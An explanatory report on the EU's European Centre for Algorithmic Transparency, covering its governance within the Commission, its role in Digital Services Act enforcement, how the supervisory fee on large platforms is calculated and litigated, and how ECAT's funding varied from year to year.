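# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency: funding, governance and place within the European Commission

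## What ECAT is and who directs its work

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a team of scientists and engineers inside the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. It studies the algorithms that large online platforms and search engines use to rank, recommend and remove content. It also supplies technical evidence to the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. The Commission launched ECAT in April 2023.

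ECAT is formally a unit of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science department, which manages it. The main user of its work is the digital policy department, DG CNECT, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) and has agreements with the JRC for algorithmic expertise.

### What the DSA asks of the largest services

The DSA, formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, entered into force on 16 November 2022. It covers businesses ranging from internet providers and cloud hosts to marketplaces and social networks, and its duties increase with the size of the service. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The Commission names these "designated services" individually, and it named the first 19 on 25 April 2023. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023),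 a set of slides that officials showed to national delegates that June, lists them as 17 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Amazon's store and Wikipedia, and two search engines, Bing and Google Search. The Commission added three more platforms in December 2023.

A provider has four months from designation to comply. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Digital Services Act* (2024), it must then carry out a yearly assessment of the risks from the design and use of its service, such as disinformation, election manipulation, violence against women online and harm to minors. It must take measures against those risks and submit to an independent audit. It must also let users refuse personalised recommendations, keep a public archive of the advertisements it has shown, and give authorities and approved researchers access to data.

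Most of this is a duty to manage risk, and the law does not prescribe how a feed should rank videos, which makes supervision hard. Suppose a provider reports that it changed its ranking system and that teenagers now see fewer videos about self-harm. To check the claim, a regulator needs records of what the system showed to which accounts before and after the change, and staff who can tell whether the change caused the drop. But the provider wrote the code, holds the data and chose the measure of success. The European Commission's July 2022 slide deck on the future centre, *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2022), listed "information asymmetries" and the companies' unilateral design choices among the core challenges for regulators.

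The Commission alone enforces the duties that apply only to designated services. National authorities, called Digital Services Coordinators, supervise the smaller services established in their own countries.

### The Commission's departments

"The Commission" can mean just the College, the group of commissioners (one from each member state) who take decisions together and may delegate the routine ones. It can also include the civil service beneath them. The civil service consists mainly of directorates-general, which correspond roughly to ministries. A career official, the Director-General, runs each one. Directorates-general are divided into directorates, and these into units of specialised staff.

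The Joint Research Centre (JRC) and DG CNECT are directorates-general of equal rank. The JRC, which began as a nuclear research body under the Euratom Treaty, carries out research and advises on almost every EU policy area. It has almost 3,000 staff at six sites in five member states, according to its *Organisation* page. DG CNECT (Communications Networks, Content and Technology, also written DG CONNECT) makes digital policy and enforces the EU's rules on online platforms, digital markets and artificial intelligence.

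### From task force to launch

Planning for ECAT started well before the DSA became law. According to the 2022 slides, the initial set-up began in December 2020, the month in which the Commission proposed the DSA. A joint JRC and DG CNECT task force on algorithmic transparency presented the slides to the e-Commerce Expert Group on 12 July 2022. It defined the new centre's role as scientific and technical support for the Commission's "exclusive supervisory and enforcement role" over the largest services. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) use nearly the same phrase in a JRC publication, which also describes ECAT as contributing expertise while the Commission enforces. Pena Fernandez is the head of ECAT.

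Recruitment began in September 2022 and included seconded national experts, officials whom national governments lend to the Commission. By March 2023 the JRC had a numbered unit for the work. The European Commission's *Protection of your personal data* (2023), a privacy notice for people who wished to receive news about ECAT, lists "Unit T.3 – Algorithmic Transparency" as the body responsible for their data. ECAT formally launched in April 2023, the same month as the first designations. Most of the staff work at the JRC's site in Seville, with colleagues in Ispra, in northern Italy, and in Brussels.

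The Commission always intended to have other sources of technical help besides ECAT. The June 2023 slides list ECAT first under building supervisory capacity, along with cooperation with PEReN (the French government's centre of expertise on digital platforms), possible agreements with other authorities, and more hiring within the Commission.

Few figures are available for ECAT's own staff. In November 2022, the news site Innovation Origins reported a planned team of 30 digital experts, 10 of whom the Commission had already hired. The Commission's questions and answers of February 2024 mention only a team of specialised experts, and ECAT's web page gave no headcount in August 2026. These sources do not show whether the team reached or exceeded 30. ECAT was still recruiting in the spring of 2026.

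### Three lines of work

The European Commission's current page on ECAT, *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026), divides the centre's activities into platform assessments and investigations, scientific research, and networking. These categories closely follow the task force's 2022 plan.

Platform assessments are the part of ECAT's work that directly supports enforcement. ECAT inspects algorithmic systems, runs technical tests of how they behave, and advises on procedures for giving regulators and researchers access to data. The 2022 plan also tasked it with analysing the transparency reports, risk assessments and audits that designated services produce. One standard way to test a recommendation system from outside is to open dummy accounts with different ages or viewing habits and record what each one is shown. Other tests require the company's internal data.

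The most concrete description of this work is in an undated job advertisement from the Joint Research Centre for an applied data scientist on ECAT's enforcement team. The tasks include designing experiments to measure the risks a platform poses and whether its countermeasures work, and requesting and analysing information about its algorithms and data sets. Staff also deal with the companies at the technical level and take part directly in investigations, "producing evidence that could be used in formal infringement cases". The advertisement proves little about what any given employee has done, but it describes the work of ECAT's staff as much closer to casework than a word like "support" would suggest.

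The same advertisement calls for knowledge of generative and agentic AI, alongside the older subjects of content recommendation and moderation. This fits the direction of enforcement. In February, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *GenAI, design features are key for 2026 DSA enforcement, commission official says* that Prabhat Agarwal, the DG CNECT director responsible for online platforms, had put generative AI and the design of services among the year's main concerns.

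ECAT's researchers study the long-term effects of algorithmic systems on society, look for ways to measure systemic risks, and develop methods for making recommender systems and search fairer and easier to inspect. Some of this work goes beyond the DSA. The Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026) invites applications to the algorithmic transparency unit from people who want to support EU policy on AI, with a focus on auditing AI systems and protecting minors. So the unit does not spend all its time on DSA cases, which matters for the later question of who should pay for it.

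Networking means sharing methods and findings with national authorities, academics, industry, civil society and the independent auditors who check designated services. ECAT also aims to be a hub for research using the data that platforms must make available under the DSA. The task force also planned to bring in outside fellows and experts.

### Two lines of authority

The names and units in the table come from the 16 November 2025 edition of *EU Whoiswho*, the official staff directory published by the Publications Office of the European Union. The left-hand column shows ECAT's line of command, and the right-hand column lists the people responsible for the enforcement that ECAT supports.

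| Level | ECAT's hierarchy, in the JRC | DSA enforcement, in DG CNECT |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | T.3, Algorithmic Transparency: Alberto Pena Fernández | Several units in Directorates D and F |
| Directorate | T, Digital Transformation and Data: Francesca Campolongo | F, Online Platforms: Society: Prabhat Agarwal (acting); D, Online Platforms: Economy: Rita Wezenbeek |
| Deputy Director-General | Bernard Magenhann (acting) | Renate Nikolay |
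| Director-General | Bernard Magenhann | Roberto Viola |
| Commissioner | Ekaterina Zaharieva, Startups, Research and Innovation | Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy |

Pena Fernández reports to Campolongo, who reports to Magenhann. In November 2025 Magenhann was also filling the vacant deputy post above hers. Zaharieva is the commissioner for the whole JRC. A Board of Governors, made up of senior representatives of the member states, advises Magenhann and the Commission on the JRC's strategy and management, but it is not part of the chain of command.

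Pena Fernández does not report to anyone in the right-hand column. The officials in the two columns have no common superior below the College, where Zaharieva and Virkkunen both sit. If DG CNECT wanted an analysis that the JRC was unwilling to provide, its officials could not order ECAT to produce it. They would have to rely on what the two departments had agreed, or raise the matter at a higher level.

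The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), which covers the costs of DSA enforcement up to the end of 2023, mentions a service level agreement and an administrative agreement between DG CNECT and the JRC for "risk assessment and algorithmic expertise". An administrative agreement is a written arrangement by which one Commission department pays another for defined work. A service level agreement normally covers a continuing service and the standard it must meet. Both agreements fall under a budget line of EUR 15.03 million for the period, and the Commission described them as essential to its supervisory tasks.

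These agreements are the closest thing DG CNECT has to a formal instrument for directing ECAT's work. A department that defines and pays for a team's tasks has considerable influence over its work, even without the power to promote or discipline its staff. The extent of that influence depends on the terms, which the cost report does not reproduce. The report also does not explain who draws up the list of tasks, whether the JRC may decline one, or who settles disagreements about priorities. It names DG CNECT as the other party but does not specify a directorate.

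ECAT's public page now appears on Knowledge4Policy, a Commission site for scientific knowledge, under the date 31 August 2026. It still places ECAT in the JRC, working closely with DG CNECT, and still names Pena Fernández as head of unit. The Joint Research Centre's vacancy for a researcher in trustworthy AI, dated 19 March 2026, also uses the unit's old name. Nothing here suggests that ECAT has left the JRC, but the directorate above it has a new name. A later, undated entry in the online directory, EU Whoiswho's *Data Intelligence for Policy (JRC.T.5)*, places a neighbouring unit, which was also renamed, under "Digital Transformation, AI and Data". The directorate's title in the 2025 edition did not include "AI". The Commission has issued new organisation charts since the 2025 directory, for DG CNECT on 1 June 2026 and for the JRC on 1 August 2026, so some of the posts in the table may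 have new holders.

### The enforcement side

DG CNECT reorganised its enforcement structure at about the time ECAT opened. By June 2023 it had put DSA work into a single directorate, Directorate F, with three units. One supervised the designated services. Another handled coordination, legal compliance and relations with member states, and supported the European Board for Digital Services, where the national coordinators meet. The third provided technological and economic expertise. DG CNECT thus had its own technical staff from the start, and ECAT added to them.

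According to the cost report, the number of DG CNECT staff working full time on DSA enforcement rose from 29 in March 2023 to 58 in September and 69 in December. These figures are not ECAT's staff numbers, and the Commission states in a footnote that they leave out other departments that help.

By November 2025 the work had spread across two directorates. Directorate F, now called Online Platforms: Society, still had three DSA units, but they now covered monitoring and cooperation, risk management and user rights, and the protection of minors together with other societal risks. Agarwal was acting director and also headed two of the units, one on an acting basis. Directorate D, Online Platforms: Economy, had one unit for coordination and regulatory compliance, one for digital markets and one for e-commerce. The encyclopaedia article *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content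 and Technology* describes Directorate D's mission as enforcing the DSA and its sister law on market power, the Digital Markets Act, from the economic side.

No unit title in either directorate mentioned technological expertise any longer. The specialists may have moved into other units, so the change does not show that DG CNECT had handed all of that work to ECAT. It does mean that ECAT's scientists no longer have a single obvious counterpart on the enforcement side, which is divided by subjects such as minors or marketplaces.

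### From a technical question to a decision

The Commission's general accounts of ECAT describe its role in investigations but do not link that role to a named case. Together with the published procedure, they show where ECAT's work fits in an investigation. The Commission gives the example of a technical question about whether a platform's recommendation system promotes illegal content.

Such a question may come from the platform's yearly risk assessment or its audit, both of which ECAT was set up to help analyse. ECAT can test the system from outside at this stage. If the results or other signs raise a suspicion, the Commission can send the company a request for information. The company has no legal obligation to answer a simple request, but the Commission has the legal power to require a reply by formal decision. ECAT's staff may help work out what to ask for, and the Joint Research Centre's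 advertisement for a data scientist lists requests for technical information among the job's tasks.

The Commission can also order access to the platform's data and algorithms, interview people and inspect company premises. For an inspection, it may need the support of the national coordinator, who may need a judge's authorisation. Access orders give ECAT its best material because they let it examine the inside of a system that it could otherwise only test from outside.

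To take further action against the company, the Commission must adopt a decision to open formal proceedings. Investigators can keep collecting evidence afterwards, and the law sets no deadline for ending the proceedings. ECAT's analysis at this stage may become part of the case. Its scientists can report how often the system showed illegal material to certain accounts, and how confident they are in that figure. The Commission decides whether this breaches the DSA, a legal judgement that DG CNECT's officials prepare.

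Before the Commission finds a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings and lets it respond. The case over TikTok's design had reached this stage by February 2026. According to CADE's *EU Commission holds fourth civil society roundtable on Digital Services Act implementation* (2026), DG CNECT briefed civil society groups that month on the TikTok case and on a new investigation into Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. Both cases concern how a system works and how it affects users, which is ECAT's field.

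The proceedings can end in several ways. The Commission may drop all or part of a case if the evidence does not support the suspicion, accept binding commitments from the company, or adopt a non-compliance decision with a fine of up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover and an order to fix the breach. If users face serious and urgent harm, it can impose interim measures, such as changes to the recommendation system. ECAT takes none of these decisions. The company can challenge them before the Court of Justice of the EU.

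The published procedure does not specify who in DG CNECT decides to send a question to ECAT, what form the answer takes, or whether the scientists see how the final decision uses their results. An outsider can follow the Commission's formal acts from the first binding request to the fine, but cannot tell from them how much ECAT's findings shaped the outcome.

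## How the supervisory fee is set and collected

The companies that ECAT helps to examine pay most of the cost of their supervision. Article 43 of the DSA obliges the Commission to charge each provider of a designated service a yearly supervisory fee. Together, the fees must cover what the Commission expects to spend on a defined set of tasks. In its cost report for 2025, the Commission put its total spending on DSA enforcement at EUR 46.14 million. Fees covered EUR 42.56 million, about 92%, and the general EU budget covered the rest.

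The fee income is "assigned revenue", which budget rules reserve for a stated purpose. Most EU income is pooled and can pay for anything in the budget, but the fees can fund only a single budget line for supervising very large online platforms.

### What the fee may pay for

Article 43(2) limits the fee to these tasks:

- designating services and ending designations
- running the public database in which platforms record why they removed or restricted content
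- running AGORA, the system through which the Commission, the national coordinators and the European Board for Digital Services exchange information
- handling cases that the Board refers to the Commission
- supporting the Board, including its secretariat
- supervising designated services, which includes investigations, inspections and decisions on breaches

The Commission pays for its other work under the DSA from the general budget. In 2025 this included monitoring national legislation and supporting enforcement against smaller services. Contracts on the same subject can be funded from different sources. According to the 2025 report, the fee paid for expertise on the risks that designated services pose to minors, while the general budget paid for a contract for guidelines on protecting minors addressed to online platforms in general.

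To estimate the cost of the fee-funded tasks, the Commission multiplies the number of staff it expects to need, including those who administer the fee, by an average cost for each type of contract. For 2027 it assumes EUR 249,969 a year for an official or temporary agent and EUR 135,293 for a contract agent, including office space, IT and social contributions. It then adds other costs, such as databases, software, outside experts, travel and Board meetings. The estimate can also include agreements between Commission departments, through which fee money can reach ECAT.

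### The yearly cycle

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), called the fee regulation here, sets the timetable. Each year, the Commission estimates its costs for the following year and collects the money before that year begins. The fee that companies paid in 2024 is a good example because it has now been through the whole cycle.

The Commission had until 30 June 2024 to publish its estimate for 2025, which came to EUR 58.219 million. Providers had until 31 August to send their latest financial statements, which determine the cap on each provider's fee. The Commission also uses the user numbers available on that date. By 30 September it had to tell each provider its provisional fee, and the provider then had two weeks to comment. Final decisions were due by 30 November and payment by 31 December. A provider that pays late owes interest at 3.5 percentage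 points above the European Central Bank's refinancing rate. If a provider does not send its accounts, the Commission presumes that it has not reached the cap, so the cap does not limit its fee.

On 31 March 2026, the Commission reported that the fee-funded tasks had cost EUR 42.566 million in 2025, leaving a surplus of EUR 15.653 million. It had already collected the fee for 2026, so it deducted the surplus from its estimate of the 2027 costs, which companies pay in 2026. A deficit raises a later bill.

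Companies that overpaid in 2024 get the money back two years later, and only as a discount on the total bill. Under the fee regulation, the discount does not depend on who overpaid, so a provider that has since left the system gets nothing back, and a newcomer shares in the discount.

### Dividing the bill

The Commission divides the total in proportion to a weight for each service, which is the product of two coefficients, U for the number of users and T for time. Written out, the wording of Article 4 of the fee regulation gives:

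**basic amount = C × (U × T) ÷ (the sum of U × T for all designated services)**

C is the total estimate, after any surplus or deficit. A provider with several designated services adds up their basic amounts.

U depends on the service's average monthly active users in the EU, whom the DSA calls "recipients". It is 1 for a service with 45 to 54.9 million users, 1.2 for one with 55 to 64.9 million, and rises by 0.2 with each further bracket of 10 million until it reaches 2 at 95 to 104.9 million, with further brackets above that. U changes only when a service enters a new bracket, so growing from 54.9 to 55 million users raises it by a fifth.

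T is the share of the year for which the service counts as designated. That period starts four months after the Commission notifies the provider of the designation, when the extra duties begin to apply, and ends four months after it notifies the provider that the designation is over. For WhatsApp, which the Commission designated on 26 January 2026, T is about 0.6 for that year.

Because the fee is paid in advance, what a service pays may not match the period in which it is supervised. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox were designated on 31 August 2026 and must comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). They will therefore owe at most a small part of the 2026 fee, and other companies will pay for nearly all of their first year of supervision. Conversely, the Commission ended the adult site Stripchat's designation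 in 2025 but still charged it a fee that November towards the costs of 2026.

A provider's supervisory fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income in the preceding financial year. If the provider belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the fee regulation bases this cap on the profit of the whole group. A provider whose group made a loss therefore pays no fee.

The Commission charges any amount above a provider's cap to the providers still below their caps, again in proportion to U × T. If this pushes another provider over its cap, the Commission repeats the step until nothing is left over.

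Suppose the total bill is EUR 40 million and there are only three providers, each with one service. Provider C's duties began on 8 August, so it counts for 146 of 365 days. Provider B has many users but a modest profit.

| | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (million) | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| U | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| U × T | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Basic amount (EUR million) | 20 | 16 | 4 |
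| Group profit (EUR billion) | 80 | 20 | 12 |
| Cap (EUR million) | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| Share of B's excess (EUR million) | 5 | – | 1 |
| Final fee (EUR million) | 25 | 10 | 5 |

The weights add up to 4, so each whole unit of weight costs EUR 10 million. B's basic amount is EUR 6 million above its cap. A and C split this excess in the ratio 2 to 0.4, so the three final fees still add up to EUR 40 million. If C's group had earned only EUR 9 billion, C's fee would be capped at EUR 4.5 million, and A would also pay the remaining EUR 0.5 million.

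In the example, A pays a quarter more than its basic amount because B had a poor year, which shows why redistribution is contentious. In its comments on the draft rule, the technology industry association CCIA (2023) recommended that services should not bear the amounts above other services' caps. The Commission kept the rule on the grounds that the fees together must cover the full cost. This assumes that some service always has room below its cap. If the caps in the example added up to less than EUR 40 million, redistribution could not raise the full sum.

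### What the companies have paid

| Fee levied in | Pays for | Carried over from an earlier year (EUR million) | Total (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | none | 45.243 |
| 2024 | 2025 | none | 58.220 |
| 2025 | 2026 | + 0.514 (deficit of 2024) | 54.819 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 2027 | − 15.653 (surplus of 2025) | 42.878 |

Euronews (2025) reported the 2024 total as EUR 58.2 million, the same sum as the EUR 58.219 million forecast above. The Commission's cost report cuts off decimals instead of rounding them.

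The total for 2025 consists of EUR 34.828 million for staff, EUR 19.477 million for other costs and the small deficit from 2024, according to the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2025). All providers paid by the deadline.

The large surplus in 2025 came in almost equal parts from lower-than-forecast spending on staff and on other costs. Staff cost EUR 21.153 million against a forecast of EUR 29.214 million, because the Commission hired 80 people for DSA work later in the year than planned. Other costs came to EUR 21.412 million against a forecast of EUR 29.005 million. The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026), which sets out the estimate for 2027, mentions lower-than-expected spending on IT, travel and Board meetings.

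The same overview puts the cost of 2027 at EUR 58.531 million before the surplus, with EUR 40.379 million for staff and EUR 18.152 million for other costs. The fee for companies falls by more than a fifth from 2025 to 2026, but the planned spending it funds rises by about 8%. Decisions on the individual fees for 2026 were due by 30 November, and payment by the end of December.

Another surplus is quite possible. The estimates for 2026 and 2027 are both based on the equivalent of 270 full-time staff on fee-funded tasks, but the Commission averaged only about 138 in 2025. It had more than that by December, since recruits arrived throughout the year, but the gap is still wide. The Commission has allowed for some delay in hiring. Its whole staff estimate for 2026 is less than the EUR 35.6 million that 270 contract agents, the cheapest category, would have cost for a full year.

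### The judgments of September 2025

Every fee depends on user numbers, but the fee regulation contains no method for counting them. It only lists the sources the Commission may use, which are the figures that providers report, information the Commission requests, and any other information available to it.

When the Commission set the first fees in 2023, it doubted that the providers' own figures were comparable. Providers had used different methods and data, and some claimed confidentiality. The Commission used data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, to calculate the number of users of every service by one method. It annexed the method to each provider's fee decision.

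On 10 September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the EU, annulled the decisions setting TikTok's and Meta's 2023 fees, which both companies had challenged. In its TikTok judgment, the General Court (2025) did not object to a common method. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers TikTok had reported. The judges accepted that the Commission had good reason to measure all the services in the same way, because a fair division of the bill depends on how large each service is relative to the others. The fee regulation also does not rank the three sources of information, so the Commission was free to choose the third.

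The Commission lost because it had put the method in implementing acts, while Article 43(4) of the DSA requires it to lay down the "detailed methodology" for the fee in delegated acts. A delegated act adds general rules to an EU law. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting one, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can object before it takes effect. An implementing act applies existing rules, in this case by fixing what one company owes, and goes through a lighter advisory procedure.

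The judges reasoned that, because the fee must be proportionate to user numbers, the way of counting users is an essential part of the methodology for setting it. The fee regulation is a delegated act, but on this point it only repeated a list of sources already in the DSA. The actual counting method was in the annexes to the implementing acts, so it did not receive the scrutiny that a delegated act does.

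The Commission argued in its defence that a detailed method would need updating from year to year, but the DSA envisages using delegated acts to keep up with changes in markets and technology. The Commission also raised the protection of business secrets, and the judges pointed out that the annex contained none of the confidential data. Finally, it described the annex as a mere explanation of its reasoning, but the judges found that the annex was a general text meant for all providers and that its title presented it as a methodology. Meta's case ended the same way, according to *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd (Dublin, Ireland) vs. European Commission* in the legal database eucrim.

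The annulment did not free the companies from paying. The General Court found no error in the obligation to pay a fee for 2023, only in how the Commission had set the amount. Immediate repayment could have left the Commission without the money to supervise the same companies, and it could not have issued a corrected bill straight away because it would first have needed a delegated act. The court therefore kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission has corrected the error, which it must do within 12 months of the judgment becoming final. The Commission could do so with a new delegated act or, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, by amending the fee regulation.

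### Appeals and newer cases

The 12 months have not started, because the Commission appealed. It lodged its appeal in the Meta case (C-744/25 P) on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. That appeal and the one in the TikTok case (C-745/25 P) both contest the finding that the Commission used the wrong legal instrument, as MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported.

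The appeals were still pending in August 2026, when Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, described the counting method as unclear. The fee regulation remained in force, with no sign of an amendment. The counting method also matters beyond the fee, as her article indicates. The General Court held that user numbers must mean the same thing for the fee as for designation, so a new method could determine whether a service near the threshold of 45 million users comes under the Commission's supervision.

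The Commission kept setting fees in the meantime. It set Stripchat's 2025 fee six days after the Meta appeal, and Stripchat's owner challenged that decision on 3 February 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat*. Meta, Google, TikTok, Amazon and Zalando also sued over their 2025 fees. In March 2026 the Commission counted eleven pending cases: these six, three actions from Meta, TikTok and Google over the 2024 fees, and the two appeals.

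Some of these companies also dispute their designations. Steve Peers, a law professor at Royal Holloway, tracks the cases in *Digital Services Act: summary and links* (2026). Zalando and Amazon lost their challenges and have appealed, and Stripchat lost its challenge in October 2026.

Google's action over its 2024 fees, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-92/25* (2025), indicates what remains in dispute. Google repeats the complaint about the user-counting method and adds that the Commission did not explain it properly. It also argues that the cap should depend on the income of Google Ireland, the company that provides the services, and not on the profits of its parent, Alphabet. The Commission answers this point in the preamble to the fee regulation, where it says that a subsidiary can draw on its group's resources. Google further challenges the redistribution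 of amounts above other providers' caps and claims that the fee covers costs unrelated to supervision.

TikTok had raised similar points about the cap, redistribution and staff costs in its first case, but the General Court did not need to rule on them. These points could matter more to the Commission's finances than the method of counting users, on which the Commission lost. A new counting method would change how companies share the bill but could leave the total the same. A ruling against redistribution would leave part of the bill unpaid whenever a provider reached its cap. In the invented example, EUR 6 million of the EUR 40 million bill would go unpaid.

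## How much ECAT receives and from which budget

ECAT received EUR 7 million from the supervisory fee in 2024 and EUR 1 million in 2025. Before 2024, its money came from the general EU budget, and the Commission has published only a combined figure for that period, which may include other recipients. The fee accounts exclude any money ECAT receives from the JRC's own budget, and there appears to be no published total.

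The sums for past years in the table come from the European Commission's *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission's tasks* (2024) and its reports of the same title from March 2025 and March 2026. The entries for 2026 and 2027 come from the fee estimates the Commission published in June 2025 and June 2026.

| Period | Amount (EUR million) | Source of the money | Cost heading | Document |
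|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2022 to 31 December 2023 | At most 15.03 | General EU budget | Institutional administrative agreements | Cost report, November 2024 |
| 2024 | 7 | Supervisory fee | Administrative agreements | Cost report, March 2025 |
| 2025 | 1 | Supervisory fee | Supervisory capacity-building activities and support | Cost report, March 2026 |
| 2026 | No sum given | – | ECAT mentioned only under DG CNECT's staff | Fee estimate, June 2025 |
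| 2027 | No sum given | – | ECAT mentioned only under DG CNECT's staff | Fee estimate, June 2026 |

### Before the fee

The EU budget paid for all of the Commission's work on the DSA until the first fees became available for 2024. Up to December 2023, the Commission spent EUR 26.14 million on the tasks that the fee would later cover, including EUR 15.03 million on agreements between EU departments.

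The Commission wrote that these agreements "include" the two between DG CNECT and the JRC on risk assessment and algorithmic expertise. There may be others, but the Commission named none, and it did not name ECAT. ECAT can therefore have received at most EUR 15.03 million under this heading, and may have received much less.

It would have been a lot of money for a team that had hired ten of its planned 30 people by November 2022. At the Commission's average cost for an official in 2023, including office space and social contributions, a full team of 30 would have cost about EUR 7.2 million over those thirteen and a half months. The rest could have gone on equipment, JRC staff outside ECAT or agreements with other departments. It could also have paid in advance for work in later years, which would fit what the Commission wrote about ECAT's funding in mid-2023.

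### The Digital Europe Programme

In June 2023, the European Commission left ECAT out of its estimate of what the fee would have to cover in 2024. It explained that other multiannual sources were "provisionally" financing the centre until 2025, and in a footnote it named the Digital Europe Programme in particular. This programme supports artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, computing and digital skills with money from the EU budget, so the public rather than the platforms was to pay for ECAT in 2024.

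The estimate included the DG CNECT staff who manage work done by or with ECAT. Under this plan, the companies would have paid for these officials but not for ECAT's scientists.

The Commission's first cost report is consistent with this. According to the report, Digital Europe covered some operational costs before the first fees arrived, while Heading 7, the part of the EU budget for administration, covered the Commission's own staff. The agreements with the JRC count as operational costs, so Digital Europe probably paid for at least part of them. The Commission did not publish the split.

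The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2023-2024* (2023), as amended that December, leaves ECAT's funding unclear. It covers EUR 983 million of spending, and two of its items include money for the Commission's own work on the DSA. One provides EUR 7.8 million for IT systems to help enforce the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. The Commission planned to procure these systems, so ECAT is unlikely to have received this money.

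The other item, EUR 25.5 million for miscellaneous support, is the more likely source. The Commission may spend it on studies and expertise, including through administrative arrangements with the JRC. But the money also covers assessing grant applications, publicising the programme's results and hiring independent experts, including some to advise on the DSA. Neither item mentions ECAT or sets aside a sum for it.

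Some of the money may also predate this work programme, since the cost report covers a period that began in November 2022, before the programme started. In an earlier programme document, written while the DSA was still a proposal, the European Commission already included the law's goals among those that Digital Europe would support.

### Why the fee paid EUR 7 million in 2024

The Commission's accounts for 2024 nevertheless list EUR 7 million, charged to the fee, for ECAT's technical and scientific support "in investigations and enforcement policies". This was about 15% of the EUR 45.75 million that the fee-funded tasks cost that year, and the largest of DG CNECT's three administrative agreements. Under the other two, both for IT services, the Commission's IT department received EUR 3.14 million and its competition department EUR 0.32 million.

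The DSA lets the fee pay for investigations of designated services, so this type of work can be charged to it. The charge is surprising because the Commission had told the companies that another source was already paying for ECAT. The Commission gave no reason for the charge in the accounts.

The accounts show that operational and administrative costs in 2024 were EUR 7.338 million above the Commission's estimate, close to the EUR 7 million charged for ECAT. The match could be partly a coincidence, because the Commission had estimated operational costs as a single sum and other items may have changed too. Slow recruitment left EUR 6.823 million of the staff estimate unspent, so the year closed with a deficit of only about half a million euros. In the 2023 estimate, the Commission had allowed for shifts between categories of operational spending, but in 2024 operational spending as a whole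 exceeded the estimate, and savings on staff covered most of the difference.

The companies bore the cost of the payment to ECAT a year later, through the fee levied in 2025. Without the payment, 2024 would have ended with a surplus of about EUR 6.5 million, which the Commission would have had to deduct from that fee. All else being equal, the fee would have been EUR 47.8 million instead of EUR 54.8 million.

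One possible explanation is that the Digital Europe money ran out sooner than expected. The Commission had called the arrangement provisional, and "until 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year. But if the fee had replaced that money, it should have continued to provide a similar amount in 2025, and it did not.

The two sources may instead have paid for different things. The Digital Europe work programme forbids the EU budget from paying the same cost twice, but it allows several sources to fund one activity and provides for the fee to co-finance the DSA's IT systems. The Commission could have treated ECAT the same way, with Digital Europe paying for the centre's set-up and the fee paying for its help with investigations. Investigations grew quickly in 2024, when the Commission opened nine formal proceedings and sent about 100 requests for information. This is an inference, as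 no published document describes such a division for ECAT.

### The fall to EUR 1 million in 2025

In its accounts for 2025, the Commission described ECAT's support in the same words as the year before. The sum fell to EUR 1 million, about 2% of the fee-funded costs, and the Commission again gave no reason.

ECAT had also moved to a different heading, which makes the two years hard to compare. The heading for administrative agreements, now limited to IT, fell from EUR 10.46 million to EUR 4.58 million. Excluding ECAT, it rose from EUR 3.46 million to EUR 4.58 million. ECAT's payment now came under supervisory capacity-building, as did a new EUR 5 million agreement with the EU's intellectual property office, which was to advise on intellectual property risks on designated services. That agreement was worth five times as much as ECAT's payment.

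The Commission ended 2025 with a surplus of more than EUR 15 million, so a shortage of fee money cannot explain the fall. A drop in enforcement is not a convincing explanation either. The Commission opened fewer new proceedings than in 2024, but it sent more than 80 requests for information, issued seven sets of preliminary findings and imposed its first fine under the DSA. Cases that have reached preliminary findings or a fine need at least as much evidence as new ones.

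The most likely explanation is an agreement that spans several years. DG CNECT may have signed one with the JRC in 2024, for work continuing into 2025 or later, and recorded the whole price in the first year. The EUR 1 million in 2025 would then be an addition to that price, and ECAT's workload could have stayed the same. Both payments to ECAT are round numbers, as prices fixed in advance often are. The cost of DG CNECT's contracts with outside firms fell similarly, from EUR 13.91 million for ten contracts in 2024 to EUR 3.54 million for nine in 2025.

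The Commission presents the figures as costs incurred in each year, so this reading holds only if it counts money when it commits it, before the JRC has done all the work. EU budget rules treat committing money and paying it as separate steps, but the Commission does not specify in its cost reports whether the figures are commitments or payments.

DG CNECT may also have needed less help from ECAT. Its staff working on fee-funded tasks rose from about 81 full-time equivalents in 2024 to 138 in 2025, and the recruits included data scientists and technology specialists. One outside contract in 2025 dealt with the transparency of recommender systems, which is ECAT's subject. If DG CNECT was replacing ECAT with its own staff and contractors, the lower payment reflects a smaller role for ECAT in enforcement. The payments alone do not show whether this or a multi-year agreement explains the lower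 amount. A third possibility is that Digital Europe or the JRC's own budget covered more of ECAT's costs in 2025.

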